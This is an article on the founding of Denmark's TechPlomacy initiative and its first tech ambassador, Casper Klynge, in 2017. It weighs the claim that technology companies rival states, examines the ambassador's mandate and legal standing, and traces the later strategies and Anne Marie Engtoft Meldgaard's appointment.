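# The founding of Denmark's TechPlomacy initiative and the first tech ambassador, 2017

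## How the post was announced and filled in 2017

Denmark's tech ambassador represents the Danish government to the technology industry and leads a foreign policy initiative that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls TechPlomacy, short for technological diplomacy. Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the post in January 2017. The ministry appointed Casper Klynge, a career diplomat, in May, and he moved to California at the end of the summer. The post still exists, with offices in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen, according to the ministry's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*.

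Samuelsen pointed out that Danish diplomats already talked to companies every day. What was new was the rank of ambassador, which Denmark was creating for dealings with a group of private firms, most of them American, because, it argued, they affect Danes as much as many countries do. The ministry called the post the first of its kind in the world, though Australia may have had one earlier, according to SBS's *Denmark to appoint ambassador to Google, Apple and Microsoft*.

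An ambassador ordinarily represents a state to another state or to an international organisation, as the Washington Post noted at the start of its report on the Danish plan, preserved in Rediff's *Denmark is naming an ambassador to deal with increasingly powerful tech companies* (2017). The host formally accepts a new ambassador, a step known as accreditation, and the ambassador hands over a letter from their own head of state. Neither step works with a company. Klynge did not expect to bring a letter from the Danish queen to the head of Facebook or Google, as Johnson reported in *As US high tech surges, Silicon Valley becomes a diplomatic outpost* (2017).

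Samuelsen had been foreign minister for two months when he announced the post. He led the Liberal Alliance, a free-market party that had joined the government on 28 November 2016. The prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, headed a coalition of his own party, Venstre, with the Liberal Alliance and the Conservatives. The coalition held a minority of seats in parliament and relied on the Danish People's Party for votes.

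### From the January conference to the California trip

On 26 January 2017 (McGinty, 2017, *Denmark's digital ambassador*), the foreign ministry held a conference in Copenhagen on the foreign service of the future. Around 200 people came from business, research, the press and other countries' foreign services. Samuelsen told them that he would appoint a "digitisation ambassador". According to the ministry's press release, a copy of which is on the Serbian Diplomatic Portal, the new diplomat's task would be dialogue and cooperation with important international players in the digital sector. Samuelsen called the appointment both a diplomatic breakthrough and a natural adaptation. He wanted the ministry to show Denmark what globalisation was about to bring.

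The Danish daily Politiken published an interview with him the next day, a Friday. Some foreign readers first learned of the plan from it, and The Local's *In world first, Denmark to name a digital ambassador* (2017) treats the interview as the moment when Samuelsen revealed the plan. McGinty correctly calls it a follow-up. Samuelsen went further in the interview than the ministry had in its press release. He told Politiken that the companies had become "a type of new nations", and that Denmark was sending them a signal that included the royal crown and its entire diplomacy. He evidently wanted the ceremonial weight of an ambassador, which a trade office would not have given him.

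He said much less about the practical details. Nobody yet knew where the ambassador would live, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to appoint world's first digital ambassador*. Martin Marcussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen who studies diplomacy, told the paper that he expected the appointment to be symbolic. He compared it to Denmark's Arctic ambassador and guessed that the office would be one person with a title and a travel budget.

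Samuelsen answered that charge in an interview that The Washington Post published on 4 February, insisting that the role was "definitely not going to be symbolic", as Vanian reported in *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'* (2017). He said Denmark wanted some influence over what the big companies put on their agendas. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR a week later, published by KPBS as *Denmark's Foreign Service Will Soon Send An Ambassador To The Tech World* (2017), he still would not say when he would fill the post, whom he would appoint, or what resources the ambassador would have.

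Samuelsen answered most fully later in the month, in an article for HuffPost. He repeated that the post was not symbolic and promised resources at headquarters and abroad. He also introduced the name TechPlomacy and broadened the proposal. In January he had announced a single diplomat with a list of companies to visit, but now the ambassador was to lead an initiative that made technology a priority across the foreign service, with every embassy taking part. Samuelsen wrote that he would start the initiative himself in Silicon Valley the following week.

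The late-February trip was his first to the United States as foreign minister. His programme included Apple, IBM, Danish startups and the think-tank Singularity University, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark stepping up tech diplomacy in Silicon Valley*. He also planned to meet researchers from Stanford and Berkeley, and American officials whose job was to bring new technology into government. Singularity University then announced a 5,000-square-metre innovation hub in Copenhagen. The Copenhagen Post's *News in Digest* counted the hub as an immediate result of the visit. That seems generous, since plans for a site that size presumably predate the visit.

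### Casper Klynge's appointment

The ministry named Klynge on Friday 26 May 2017. Adam Satariano of The New York Times later reported in *The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry* (2019) that about 55 people had applied. In its press release, reproduced by NordenBladet, the ministry announced that Klynge would live in Silicon Valley, work worldwide and begin "after the summer". This settled the location, which Samuelsen had left open in January. The ministry also promised staff in both California and Copenhagen, which ruled out Marcussen's one-person office.

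Klynge was 43 and had spent three years as ambassador in Jakarta. He covered Indonesia, Timor-Leste, Papua New Guinea and the regional organisation ASEAN, according to Øresund Startups' *Denmark appoints new tech ambassador to lead tech diplomacy*. Before that, according to Satariano, he spent 18 months on reconstruction in Afghanistan and two years leading a crisis management mission in Kosovo. Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018) also lists Darfur and places the Afghan posting in Helmand province.

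Klynge's career had not been technical. He trained as a political scientist, and although the ministry noted that he had worked on digitisation and written about it, most of its summary concerned security policy, development aid and export promotion. The ministry chose an experienced diplomat who could learn the industry rather than recruiting from the industry, which suggests that it took the word "ambassador" fairly literally.

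Klynge gave his first long interviews before he had left his old job. He spoke to Reuters in Copenhagen in mid-June, and the interview appeared on 19 June as *Silicon Valley giants outrank many nations, says first 'techplomat'* (Jacobsen, 2017). He said his aims were to help Denmark understand rapid changes in digital technology and to promote Danish interests and values, and he presented the new channel of communication as useful to the companies too. He also raised terrorism. After attacks in London, Facebook had said it was ready to discuss how to keep terrorist organisations off its network, and Klynge took this as a sign of the kind of conversation he might have.

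In late June, while commuting between Jakarta and California, Klynge said in ScandAsia's *Casper Klynge; From Jakarta to Silicon Valley* that he had no clear answer yet on how the job would work. He called it "virgin territory" and spoke of building a "learning organisation". Several large companies had already contacted him to learn more. In July he admitted to Johnson that he did not know what the companies would say when he approached them.

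He left Jakarta ahead of schedule, and his successor arrived in September, according to ScandAsia's *Rasmus Kristensen*. Sources differ slightly on when he started the new post. Jacobsen gives 1 September, while the World Economic Forum (2023) gives August, when Johnson expected him to settle in. A move to Palo Alto in the last days of August and a formal start on 1 September would fit all three. A year later, Mountain View Voice reported that he had arrived in the autumn, which is probably a less precise reference to the same weeks.

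### Titles and dates

The ambassador's title changed almost at once. In January the ministry used "digitisation ambassador" in English, and newspapers wrote "digital ambassador" or "ambassador for digitalisation". These look like different translations of one Danish title. Nine days after the conference, Samuelsen spoke of the need for "a tech ambassador" in the Washington Post interview, in a passage that The Next Web's *Denmark is appointing an ambassador to big tech* (2017) quotes. He used the same title in HuffPost. By May the ministry called the post ambassador for technology and digitization in full and "tech ambassador" for short.

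The ministry kept "digitisation" in the title and put a broader word in front of it. Samuelsen did not explain the change in these statements, but the most likely reason is that the old title had become too narrow. "Digitisation" usually means moving records and services onto computers, and by February he was talking about artificial intelligence and driverless cars. The press took longer to adjust. On the day of Klynge's appointment, The Local still called him the digital ambassador, and the old name also appears in the headline of the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*.

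Sources date the start of the initiative anywhere from January to mid-2017, mostly because they are dating different events. Samuelsen announced the post in January. In February he named the larger initiative and launched it with his trip to California. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador writes in *What is TechPlomacy?* that Denmark made technology a priority of its foreign and security policy in "mid-2017", and that the government's Foreign and Security Policy Strategy 2017–18 was the first document to set out the initiative's purpose. *Diplomacy in the Digital Age* (Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard, 2020) dates both the priority and the appointment to mid-2017.

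January is the right month for the post itself, but there is some case for the later date. Samuelsen argued in February that technology needed to be a foreign policy priority, which suggests the government had not yet made it one. By 19 June, Jacobsen listed technological diplomacy as one of Denmark's five priorities, alongside national security, Brexit, the Arctic, and a combined priority of migration, instability and terrorism.

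### The data centre in Odense

A week before the conference, on 19 January, Facebook had announced that it would build a data centre on the outskirts of Odense, Denmark's third-largest city. It would be the company's third outside the United States, after those in Sweden and Ireland. According to Fortune's *Facebook to Build Third Foreign Data Center in Denmark* (2017), Facebook put the cost at more than $100 million and promised 150 jobs once the centre was running, which it expected in 2020. The company had bought the land the previous October without saying what it was for.

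The foreign ministry claimed some of the credit, describing the decision as the culmination of three years of preparations, according to The Local's *Facebook to build new data centre in Denmark* (2017). Much of that work fell to Invest in Denmark, the ministry's agency for attracting foreign companies. The agency had also courted Apple for three years before Apple chose Viborg, in western Denmark, for a data centre in 2015. In Invest in Denmark's *Facebook establishes large data centre in Odense*, Samuelsen thanks the agency, a regional investment body and the city of Odense. He says he cares about foreign firms because they make up 1% of companies in Denmark but account for 20% of the jobs.

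It is hard to judge how much the three years of courtship mattered, since the claim that they did comes from the people who did the courting. Facebook's director of data centre operations talked about renewable power and a cold climate that would help cool the servers. The Danish energy minister credited the electricity system, good fibre connections and competitive power prices. Facebook might have come to Denmark for these reasons anyway.

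Critics were still suspicious of the timing, telling NPR that Samuelsen was using investments by Facebook and Apple, together worth more than $1 billion, to advertise Denmark to the next company. He denied that the ambassador was a sales gimmick, but his own statements give the critics a good deal of support. He had cited both companies' data centres to The Washington Post as examples of the job-creating projects he wanted the ambassador to work on. When he explained in late May why Denmark needed strong ties with these firms, The Times of Israel's *Denmark says world needs TechPlomacy alongside diplomacy* listed new jobs first among his reasons, ahead of data collection and the fight against terrorism.

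Investment was certainly one motive, and Samuelsen hardly hid it, but it is less convincing as the only one. The ministry's own agency, Invest in Denmark, had just helped to win two data centres without any ambassador to the industry. If more data centres had been the whole aim, the obvious step was to give the agency more money. Samuelsen had also inherited the Odense deal, since preparations for it began around the start of 2014, long before he took office. In HuffPost he treated the new facilities as proof that technology already mattered to Denmark's export and investment policy, and argued that it was time to go beyond that. He had also told The Washington Post, in the interview where he praised the data centres, that the amount of data held by companies like Facebook and Google raised big questions about privacy and the position of states.

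## The argument that technology companies have the influence of states

Samuelsen explained the new post in short statements between January and May 2017. He repeatedly claimed that technology companies are as large as national economies, that they affect daily life in Denmark more than many countries do, and that technology changes faster than governments can follow. He concluded that Danish diplomacy had to reach companies as well as countries. The claim about size is mostly wrong, but his conclusion does not depend on it.

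### Samuelsen's reasoning

Samuelsen argued in the January announcement, which Diplomatic Portal reprinted, that companies such as Google, IBM, Apple and Microsoft had more economic strength and more effect on everyday life than many of the countries where Denmark keeps embassies. He measured their size by market value, the price of all of a company's shares at one moment. He referred Politiken to a Financial Times report that, according to The Local, showed Apple and Google would narrowly miss a place in the G20 if they were countries. In HuffPost he wrote that some companies had market values "outranking the GDP of most nations", and he told NPR that they had "economies which are as big as countries".

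In May he told The Times of Israel that some of these companies affect Danes more than Iceland or Greece does, because Danes deal with Google, Facebook or Twitter every day.

On the speed of change, he told NPR that half of all the data ever assembled dated from the previous two years. If the world's stock of data doubles every two years, that is true in any year, so the figure describes steady growth rather than a sudden break. Steady doubling could still cause trouble for a government that needs years to pass a law. In HuffPost, Samuelsen called the pace "mind-blowing". He saw no need to add to the hype about robots taking over, but he argued that Denmark could not just wait and watch. In the passage that The Next Web quotes, he argued that Denmark should have a say in the new technologies because they would be part of Danes' everyday lives.

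His argument was also more limited than his phrase "new nations" implies. He wrote in HuffPost that companies were not the only relevant actors, and that he also wanted relations with universities, civil society groups, cities and regions. He did not expect Denmark always to share the companies' interests. They would agree and disagree, as Denmark does with any foreign government, and he considered both good reasons to talk. The ambassador would supplement ordinary diplomacy with states.

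### Comparing a company with a country

The claim that technology companies are comparable to countries in economic terms spread quickly. It appeared in Reuters' *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), a version of Jacobsen's June interview with Klynge. Denmark's gross domestic product in 2016 was about $310 billion, between the market values of Facebook ($437 billion) and the software company Oracle ($185 billion).

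GDP measures what a country produces in one year, while market value is the price of a company at one moment and reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Comparing the two is like comparing one person's salary with the price of another person's house. In March 2016, Apple's shares were worth about $580 billion, almost thirteen times the profit it made in that financial year. The nearest equivalent for Denmark would be a market price for all the country's future income, which does not exist.

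Others compared companies' revenue with countries' GDP. SBS compared Apple with Chile and Portugal, and in 2018 Klynge equated Apple's turnover with Denmark's GDP in The National's *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador*. Annual revenue, like GDP, covers a single year, but it includes the money a company passes on to its suppliers. GDP excludes such purchases to avoid counting the same goods twice.

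De Grauwe and Camerman (2002) had explained this error in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, fifteen years before Samuelsen's announcement. They were answering a popular claim, based on company sales, that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. In their example, a steelmaker sells wire to a tyre company, which sells tyres to a carmaker. If the wire costs $1 million, the tyres $3 million and the finished cars $10 million, total sales are $14 million, but the final buyers have received only $10 million worth of cars. The remedy is to count each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. The three firms then count for $1 million, $2 million and $7 million, which add up to $10 million.

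When De Grauwe and Camerman ranked companies by value added for the year 2000, the number of corporations in the top 100 fell from 51 to 37, and only Walmart and Exxon made the top 50. Denmark came 25th, with a GDP more than twice Walmart's value added. They admitted that their method was rough. They calculated value added for five large industrial companies, found that it averaged about 25% of sales, and applied that ratio to the other industrial companies. For service companies they used 35%.

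### Apple and Denmark in 2016

Apple's accounts allow a closer estimate. Value added also equals what a firm pays its workers plus what it earns on its capital, so De Grauwe and Camerman added total wages, profit before tax, and depreciation and amortisation (the yearly loss in value of equipment and other assets).

Apple's *Q4 FY16 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2016) give two of these for the year to 24 September 2016: a pre-tax profit of $61.4 billion, and depreciation and amortisation of $10.5 billion. Apple's value added by this method was therefore at least $71.9 billion. The accounts do not give total wages, but if all of the $24.2 billion Apple spent on research, sales and administration had been pay, value added would have been $96.1 billion. That is probably too high, because this spending also covers things like advertising and rent. Apple records some pay under the cost of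 the goods it sells, but probably not enough to make much difference, since less than a fifth of its share-based pay appears there.

| Measure of Apple | Amount | Compared with Denmark's GDP ($310 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, March 2016 | about $580 billion | 187% |
| Revenue, year to September 2016 | $216 billion | 70% |
| Value added, same year (estimate) | $72–96 billion | 23–31% |

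By the measure comparable to GDP, Apple was between a quarter and a third of Denmark's size. Klynge's comparison is wrong even if Apple is measured by revenue, which would have had to grow by more than 40% after 2016 to equal Danish GDP.

De Grauwe and Camerman's 25% rule understates Apple's value added. It would have given only $54 billion, well below the true minimum, because Apple makes far more profit on each dollar of sales than the carmakers and oil companies in their sample. In *Factoid watch*, the economist Quiggin (2003) accepted their correction but pointed out that value added leaves out subcontractors tied to a single large company, and he thought most comparisons with GDP should include them. This matters for Apple, which relies on other firms to make its products. But even if Apple were credited with everything its suppliers produced for it, the total could not exceed its revenue,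 which was still 30% below Denmark's GDP.

Samuelsen's claim holds up in its most modest form. He said in January that the companies were economically stronger than "many" countries with a Danish embassy, and a value added of $72 billion or more exceeds the GDP of many countries. In May he named Iceland and Greece. Apple was larger than Iceland, whose economy was too small to appear in De Grauwe and Camerman's top 100, but smaller than Greece, which already had a GDP of $112 billion in 2000.

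### Influence without size

Samuelsen, though, was comparing the companies with Iceland and Greece by how often Danes come into contact with them, not by GDP. A firm can matter a great deal to people without producing much. De Grauwe and Camerman accepted this, writing that size and power are only loosely related and that power is much harder to measure.

The companies control some things that foreign governments do not. Facebook decides which posts and accounts to remove from a service that Danes use daily. Samuelsen said that companies could help against terrorism by taking accounts down quickly, and they can do this faster than any Danish court. Klynge stressed to Reuters how much personal data the companies hold. They also choose which country gets their next data centre. In an interview with Rubin and Bojesen (2019), in *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*, Klynge also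 pointed to the use of social media for disinformation campaigns during elections. He said that in many areas the companies behave as independent actors in foreign policy.

States have powers that companies lack, including the power to make laws that companies must follow. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen that he had heard a great many complaints about it in Silicon Valley. Companies would probably not have complained so much about a law they could ignore. States also collect taxes, and Apple paid $10.4 billion in income taxes in its 2016 financial year. States have armies and borders, and they sign treaties. They also last longer than companies. De Grauwe and Camerman found that about half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 were no longer among the largest by 2000.

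Greece is an awkward example for Samuelsen. Few Danes deal with the Greek government on an ordinary day, but Greece votes on the EU laws that bind Denmark. Many refugees and migrants also entered the EU through Greece in 2015 and 2016, and migration was the first priority in the foreign policy strategy that Samuelsen's government published a few weeks after his interview. People who judge influence by daily contact tend to overlook the kinds that are noticed only in a crisis.

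The EU's GDPR also counts against the strong claim, which Klynge made to The National, that governments would not be able to regulate because of the pace of change. He said the industry could not regulate itself either. By 2019 he was praising California for passing a law similar to the GDPR. But Denmark could not have regulated the industry this way alone. A country of under six million people has little influence over a company based in California except through the EU, where it is one of many members.

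A narrower argument is sounder than the one about new nations. A few companies, most of them based abroad, make decisions about speech and personal data that affect more Danes on a normal day than the decisions of most foreign governments do. Denmark regulates these companies slowly and largely through the European Union, so it makes sense for the government to have people nearby who can find out what the companies are planning and argue with them about it. This argument does not depend on the companies resembling states. When Klynge answered the objection that an ambassador puts them on a level with governments, he said that they are not nation states and never will be, and that the point of talking to them was to regain some democratic influence over technology.

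The argument is no reason to prefer an ambassador to a regulator, since only the regulator can impose fines. But fines were not always much of a threat. In May 2017, as Reuters noted, the French data protection authority fined Facebook €150,000, a trivial sum for a company worth $437 billion.

### The ministry's later versions

The Danish government soon moved towards the narrower argument in its official strategy. Its *Udenrigs- og Sikkerhedspolitisk Strategi 2017-2018* (Foreign and Security Policy Strategy 2017–18), published in June 2017, justified TechPlomacy on the grounds that leading technology companies and other digital actors affect Danes' working lives, social lives and even security to a large and growing extent. It did not compare the size of companies and countries. It added that the companies' and other actors' influence "perhaps even" exceeds that of many countries, a much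 more careful claim than Samuelsen had been making to reporters.

The caution did not last. In a later account of the initiative, written while it still had staff in Beijing, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador set out three connected trends:

1. Technology is driving far-reaching changes in society that cross borders very quickly. Examples include the effects of automation on jobs, of social media on elections and of digital business models on taxation.
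2. The companies behind these technologies have become so influential that their economic and political power matches or surpasses that of states, while policymakers find it harder and harder to keep up.
3. New technologies and powerful companies are together changing relations between states, as in the international dispute over 5G mobile networks.

The second trend brings back the claim about the companies' size and strengthens it, because the office now wrote of "nation states" in general where Samuelsen had written of "many" countries. The third also concerns rivalry between states, which goes beyond Samuelsen's main argument in early 2017 that the companies were new powers alongside states. By 2019 Klynge was describing a technology race between the United States and China, with Europe somewhat on the sidelines.

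Klynge and colleagues argued in 2020 that fast-moving technology and the influence of multinational companies challenge governments and diplomatic services around the world and create a "diplomatic deficit". Klynge's own office existed to solve this problem. The term is apt because a foreign ministry can lack contacts and knowledge where important decisions are made, whether or not the companies making them are the size of countries. But it gives no way to tell how large the deficit is or when a ministry has closed it.

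Academics have since taken up both the phrase and the bolder claim about power. In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) repeat that the companies match or surpass many states economically and politically, and add their own argument that expertise makes technology companies more powerful than most states. Expertise is a better basis for the claim than market value, and it fits the claim about speed, since governments often depend on the companies to explain their own products. But expertise gives a company power over its own field, and Bjola and Kornprobst do not show that this makes it more powerful overall than most states.

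Artificial intelligence had a small part in the argument at first. Samuelsen did not mention it in the January announcement. In February he put it first in a list of seven technologies in HuffPost, but he based no separate argument on it. The strategy's chapter on technological diplomacy covers the growth of data and computing power but leaves AI out. Klynge gave it more weight in 2018, when he named it among the technologies that raise "existential issues for countries", and in 2019 he warned about deepfakes, fake video and audio made with AI. The office's account of the three trends describes AI as both a threat to jobs and a field of competition between states, and "responsible artificial intelligence" is one of the subjects of the office's daily work. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark now puts AI governance first in its list of those subjects. It still describes the companies'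 economic and political power as rivalling that of nation states, but no longer adds that the companies may surpass them.

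## The ambassador's mandate and its place in Danish foreign policy

Samuelsen's reasons for Denmark to talk to technology companies left open what the ambassador should ask for. He and Klynge agreed in 2017 that the ambassador should find out about coming developments in technology and report them home. It was less clear how hard the ambassador should push the companies, or how much time to spend winning business for Denmark.

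### What Samuelsen and Klynge wanted from the job

In HuffPost, Samuelsen gave TechPlomacy two purposes: to learn more about technology abroad, and to use Denmark's strengths to promote its interests and values. For the first purpose, embassies would become "satellite outposts" that sent information home for use in policy. Some of it would concern security, such as drones and data protection, and some would help Denmark use new technology in development aid. He thought it just as important to inform the rest of Danish society, on subjects from schools and hospitals to the labour market. Under this plan, the ambassador would lead a reporting network as well as meeting with companies.

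The second purpose relied on Denmark's reputation. The European Commission had ranked the country first in its 2016 index of digital economies, and Samuelsen described this as a kind of "soft power". He admitted that Denmark had some weaknesses despite the ranking. It needed more IT specialists, too many of its companies had been slow to digitise, and it had a deficit in online trade.

Around the time he started, Klynge described four roles in GovInsider's *Meet the world's first Tech Ambassador*: building partnerships, shaping companies' opinions, spotting new trends and overhauling the foreign ministry itself. He had a mandate "to disagree, to convince, and to express concern", which is firmer than anything in Samuelsen's article, and he expected data protection to be a critical subject. To show why Denmark needed to spot trends early, he cited Uber, which had entered a market that was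 not ready for how it operated.

His fourth role also went further than Samuelsen's plan. Samuelsen had asked embassies to prioritize technology, while Klynge wanted to lead the digital transformation of the whole ministry. He also saw uses for technology outside rich countries. He suggested that blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records that are hard to alter, could help fight corruption in Indonesia, and that drones could show aid workers what people needed after a disaster.

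*Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026), an article in the journal Baltic Region, describes the ambassador's initial mandate as working with Bay Area companies to attract investment and help Danish firms expand abroad, and dealing with governments and international organisations on technology issues. According to the article, the role grew over time to include subjects such as disinformation and online terrorism.

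That sequence is doubtful. Klynge was already talking about terrorism and fake news to GovInsider in 2017, and Samuelsen, in HuffPost, had brought up investment mainly to argue for going beyond it. The article is also careless in places, giving the second ambassador's name as Mette Mølgaard. But it is right that the mandate included business from the start. Klynge told GovInsider that he wanted start-ups to set up in Denmark, and mentioned financial technology and healthcare as fields Danish start-ups were trying to enter.

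### Promoting business and pressing companies

These jobs can conflict, most obviously over tax. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists digital taxation among its daily subjects and says the mandate also included export and investment promotion. A diplomat who hopes a company will build its next data centre in Denmark has a reason to go easy on its tax arrangements and its privacy practices, and the company presumably knows this.

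Klynge also needed people inside the companies to tell him early what they were planning, and they would probably tell him less if he criticised them in the newspapers.

Ordinary embassies also promote exports and deliver complaints to the same government, and they are not expected to give up either task. Sometimes the aims coincide. Klynge gave the example of running data centres on clean energy, which could bring Denmark investment and serve its climate policy. Denmark has no similar bargain to offer when it wants a company to pay more tax.

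Klynge became less polite towards technology companies over time, which is evidence against the idea that the hope of investment kept him quiet. He visited Washington one December, probably in 2017, for a panel discussion with a White House adviser and a former US chief technology officer. *Introducing TechPlomacy*, which reports on the visit, contrasts him with government institutions that "take aim at" technology firms and presents him as someone who would nurture relationships with them. By July 2018 he was telling Mountain View Voice that the job was about "checks and balances" and about "gradually forcing through" a sense of responsibility to society at the companies' headquarters. He acknowledged the change, saying that "in the beginning we were playing nice".

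Still, general criticism is easy to make. Klynge told Mountain View Voice that the companies differed greatly in their willingness to deal with him, but he was reluctant to name the difficult ones. He may have been exercising ordinary diplomatic discretion or protecting his access. His reluctance is also consistent with not wanting to upset a possible investor.

### How the office raises a concern

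The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador divides its work into two parts. In the first, it acts as an embassy would:

1. A Danish authority has a question or a concern. It may want to know what to expect from self-driving vehicles, for instance, or how the gene-editing technique CRISPR will change healthcare.
2. The office takes this to the companies in what it calls a "direct and frank dialogue". It hopes to influence the direction of the technology, but it also wants Denmark to be better prepared if that fails.
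3. It reports what it learns to policymakers at home, through diplomatic cables and also through social media, videos and a podcast called TechPlomacy Talk.

The office cannot fine companies or change laws, so its reports matter only if a ministry, a regulator or parliament acts on them.

The office describes this method in general terms and gives no example of a concern it took from a Danish authority to a company and the answer it brought back. That is unsurprising, since diplomats seldom publish their cables, but it makes the method hard to assess. Outsiders can see which subjects the office raises, but not whether a company changed its plans after a Danish question or whether an authority in Copenhagen acted differently because of the answer. Klynge's Uber example is concrete, but Uber arrived before Denmark had a tech ambassador to give warning.

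The second part of the office's work is trying to influence international debate on technology policy through alliances with other governments, through international organisations, and through partnerships that include companies and civil society. Klynge did not include this among the four roles he described to GovInsider, although Samuelsen had promised in HuffPost to promote the subject through "classic" diplomacy as well. This work later took up much more of the ministry's plans.

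### Offices, staff and legal standing

Klynge worked in Palo Alto, and two more teams worked in Copenhagen and Beijing. The choice of Beijing fits Samuelsen's February article, which named Alibaba and Shenzhen alongside Google and Silicon Valley. An office in China also made it easier to claim that the ambassador dealt with the whole technology industry, not just its American part.

The *Team* page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, from the time of Klynge's successor, describes a mix of career diplomats, technology experts, entrepreneurs, security professionals and students. The office's main account of TechPlomacy gives neither a headcount nor a budget. The omission matters because Samuelsen had answered the charge of symbolism by promising resources, and the size of the budget would be the simplest test of that promise.

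Klynge's legal position was unusual. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which sets the rules for embassies, covers relations between states, so no company could accredit him or send him home. The Danish government gave him the rank of ambassador, and any immunity he had in California could only have come from the United States. The office compares the way it works to "all other embassies" but does not mention accreditation.

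Marcussen's comparison with the Arctic ambassador was legally sound. Both titles show which subject a diplomat covers and how seriously the government takes it, but neither requires anyone to receive that diplomat. Klynge could ask for a meeting as any lobbyist could, but he spoke for a government that helps make EU law.

This arrangement also gave Klynge wider reach than an ambassador to a state or a consul, who each have a territory. He had what the ministry called a global mandate, so he could deal with a company's headquarters in one country and its regional office in another. But nobody had settled how he and the companies should behave toward each other. Klynge told the Internet Health Report that they did not yet share an idea of what an embassy was for, and he called the operation "an embassy startup". He described it to Mountain View Voice as a "foreign policy experiment", although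 he did not expect the role of ambassador to the industry to disappear.

### The 2017–18 strategy

The ministry appointed Klynge nearly three weeks before the government published the policy he was to carry out. Samuelsen and the development minister, Ulla Tørnæs, presented that policy, the Foreign and Security Policy Strategy 2017–18, on 14 June 2017. The Copenhagen Post's *Government presents new foreign policy strategy* (2017) listed migration, terrorism, Brexit and the Arctic in the line below its headline but omitted technology, the least familiar of the strategy's five themes and perhaps the easiest to leave out.

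According to *A small state addressing big problems* (2020), a report published by the Danish Institute for International Studies, the strategy was Denmark's first forward-looking one to cover foreign and security policy together. It officially guided both the foreign ministry and the defence ministry. Inclusion in the strategy therefore gave TechPlomacy a firmer basis than a minister's interviews, although the strategy was only meant to last two years.

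In the strategy, the government made digitalisation and technological development a priority of foreign policy. *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* summarises TechPlomacy's aims as strengthening the "Danish voice" in international technology circles and creating partnerships between Danish and foreign organisations. The government also called for closer international cooperation on regulating new technologies. In the introduction, it wrote that Danish companies should have good opportunities to succeed in international markets and to keep ahead of technological development.

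Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs often called the new priority "crosscutting", meaning that technology would span policy areas rather than be a separate subject for one office, as consular help is. The mandate covered cyber security, development aid, trade promotion and the concerns of other ministries. It applied to Denmark's relations with individual countries and to its work in the EU and other international organisations. In development policy, for example, the ministry's *Denmark at the digital forfront* makes digitalisation a strategic priority and presents Denmark's digital public sector as experience to draw on.

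The broad mandate let the ambassador take up almost any issue, but it did not oblige other diplomats to follow the ambassador's lead. An embassy in a country with few technology firms could presumably agree that technology was a priority without changing its work. Samuelsen had wanted every embassy to report on technology, but it is unclear how many did.

Sweden later organised the work more narrowly. Its Ambassador for International Cyber and Digital Affairs sits in the foreign ministry's security department and has no offices abroad, according to *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states*. The Danish foreign ministry's organisation chart of January 2024 already listed Techplomacy as a department headed by the ambassador, so the article overstates the difference between the two countries when it calls the Danish ambassador an autonomous unit.

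The government renewed the priority in its next strategy, for 2019–20, published in November 2018. *Denmark unveils new foreign affairs and security police* (Wenande, 2018) lists "the new digital world order" among the key areas, along with economic diplomacy, the Arctic and a strong EU.

### Innovation Centre Denmark and Invest in Denmark

Denmark already had people working on technology in Silicon Valley. Innovation Centre Denmark (ICDK), which the foreign ministry runs with the Ministry of Higher Education and Science, has a branch there. In 2025 it had six others, in Boston, Munich, Bangalore, Shanghai, Seoul and Tel Aviv. The centres advise Danish start-ups, larger companies and researchers, and connect them with useful contacts abroad. ICDK says it aims to serve both firms that develop digital technology and older firms that might lose out to it.

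Invest in Denmark brings foreign companies to Denmark, as it did with Apple and Facebook. An American firm that wants a site near Odense would therefore go to Invest in Denmark, while a Danish start-up that wants contacts in California would go to the innovation centre. A Danish authority worried about what the American firm does with people's data would go to the tech ambassador.

In practice the division is less clear. FST Government interviewed Martin Rune Hoxer, the director of the innovation centre in Shanghai, to explain the tech envoy's role in China. The ambassador's department has also kept some commercial work. In March 2026 it and the European Commission invited companies to an event in Copenhagen about an EU scheme to help European technology firms expand abroad, according to IT-Branchen's *The EU Tech Business Offer*. Helping European firms probably causes less conflict than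 courting American ones, because Denmark isn't asking for favours from the companies it wants to criticise.

In its organisation chart of August 2026, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark places Techplomacy under the state secretary for foreign policy, in the same group as security policy and economic security. Invest in Denmark and the department for exports and innovation are under the state secretary for trade and investments. The ambassador therefore does not report to the official whose task is to bring in investment, but the conflict between investment and criticism remains because the same minister is responsible for both.

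### New strategies and new ambassadors

Klynge left at the end of February 2020. Later that year, the Social Democratic foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, chose Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard as the new tech ambassador. She was 33 and had spent three years at the World Economic Forum. She became the youngest ambassador in Danish history, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*. Kofod kept the post that his political opponents had created, but he was not satisfied with it. He called for a new strategy and a "tech version 2.0", with clearer goals for getting tech companies to behave as good citizens.

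The new strategy, for 2021–23, was Denmark's first devoted entirely to tech diplomacy. Digital Watch's *Denmark’s Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) lists its three priorities as responsible, democratic and secure technological development; Denmark's own safety and security; and global digital governance based on democracy and human rights. Attracting investment was not among them. The government expected companies to take responsibility in proportion to their size and impact, and promised a council to advise the ambassador.

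The strategy still provided for a team in Beijing, but the office appears to have closed it before Kofod's term as foreign minister ended. *The TechPlomacy Approach*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, pictures him as foreign minister and mentions only Silicon Valley and Copenhagen.

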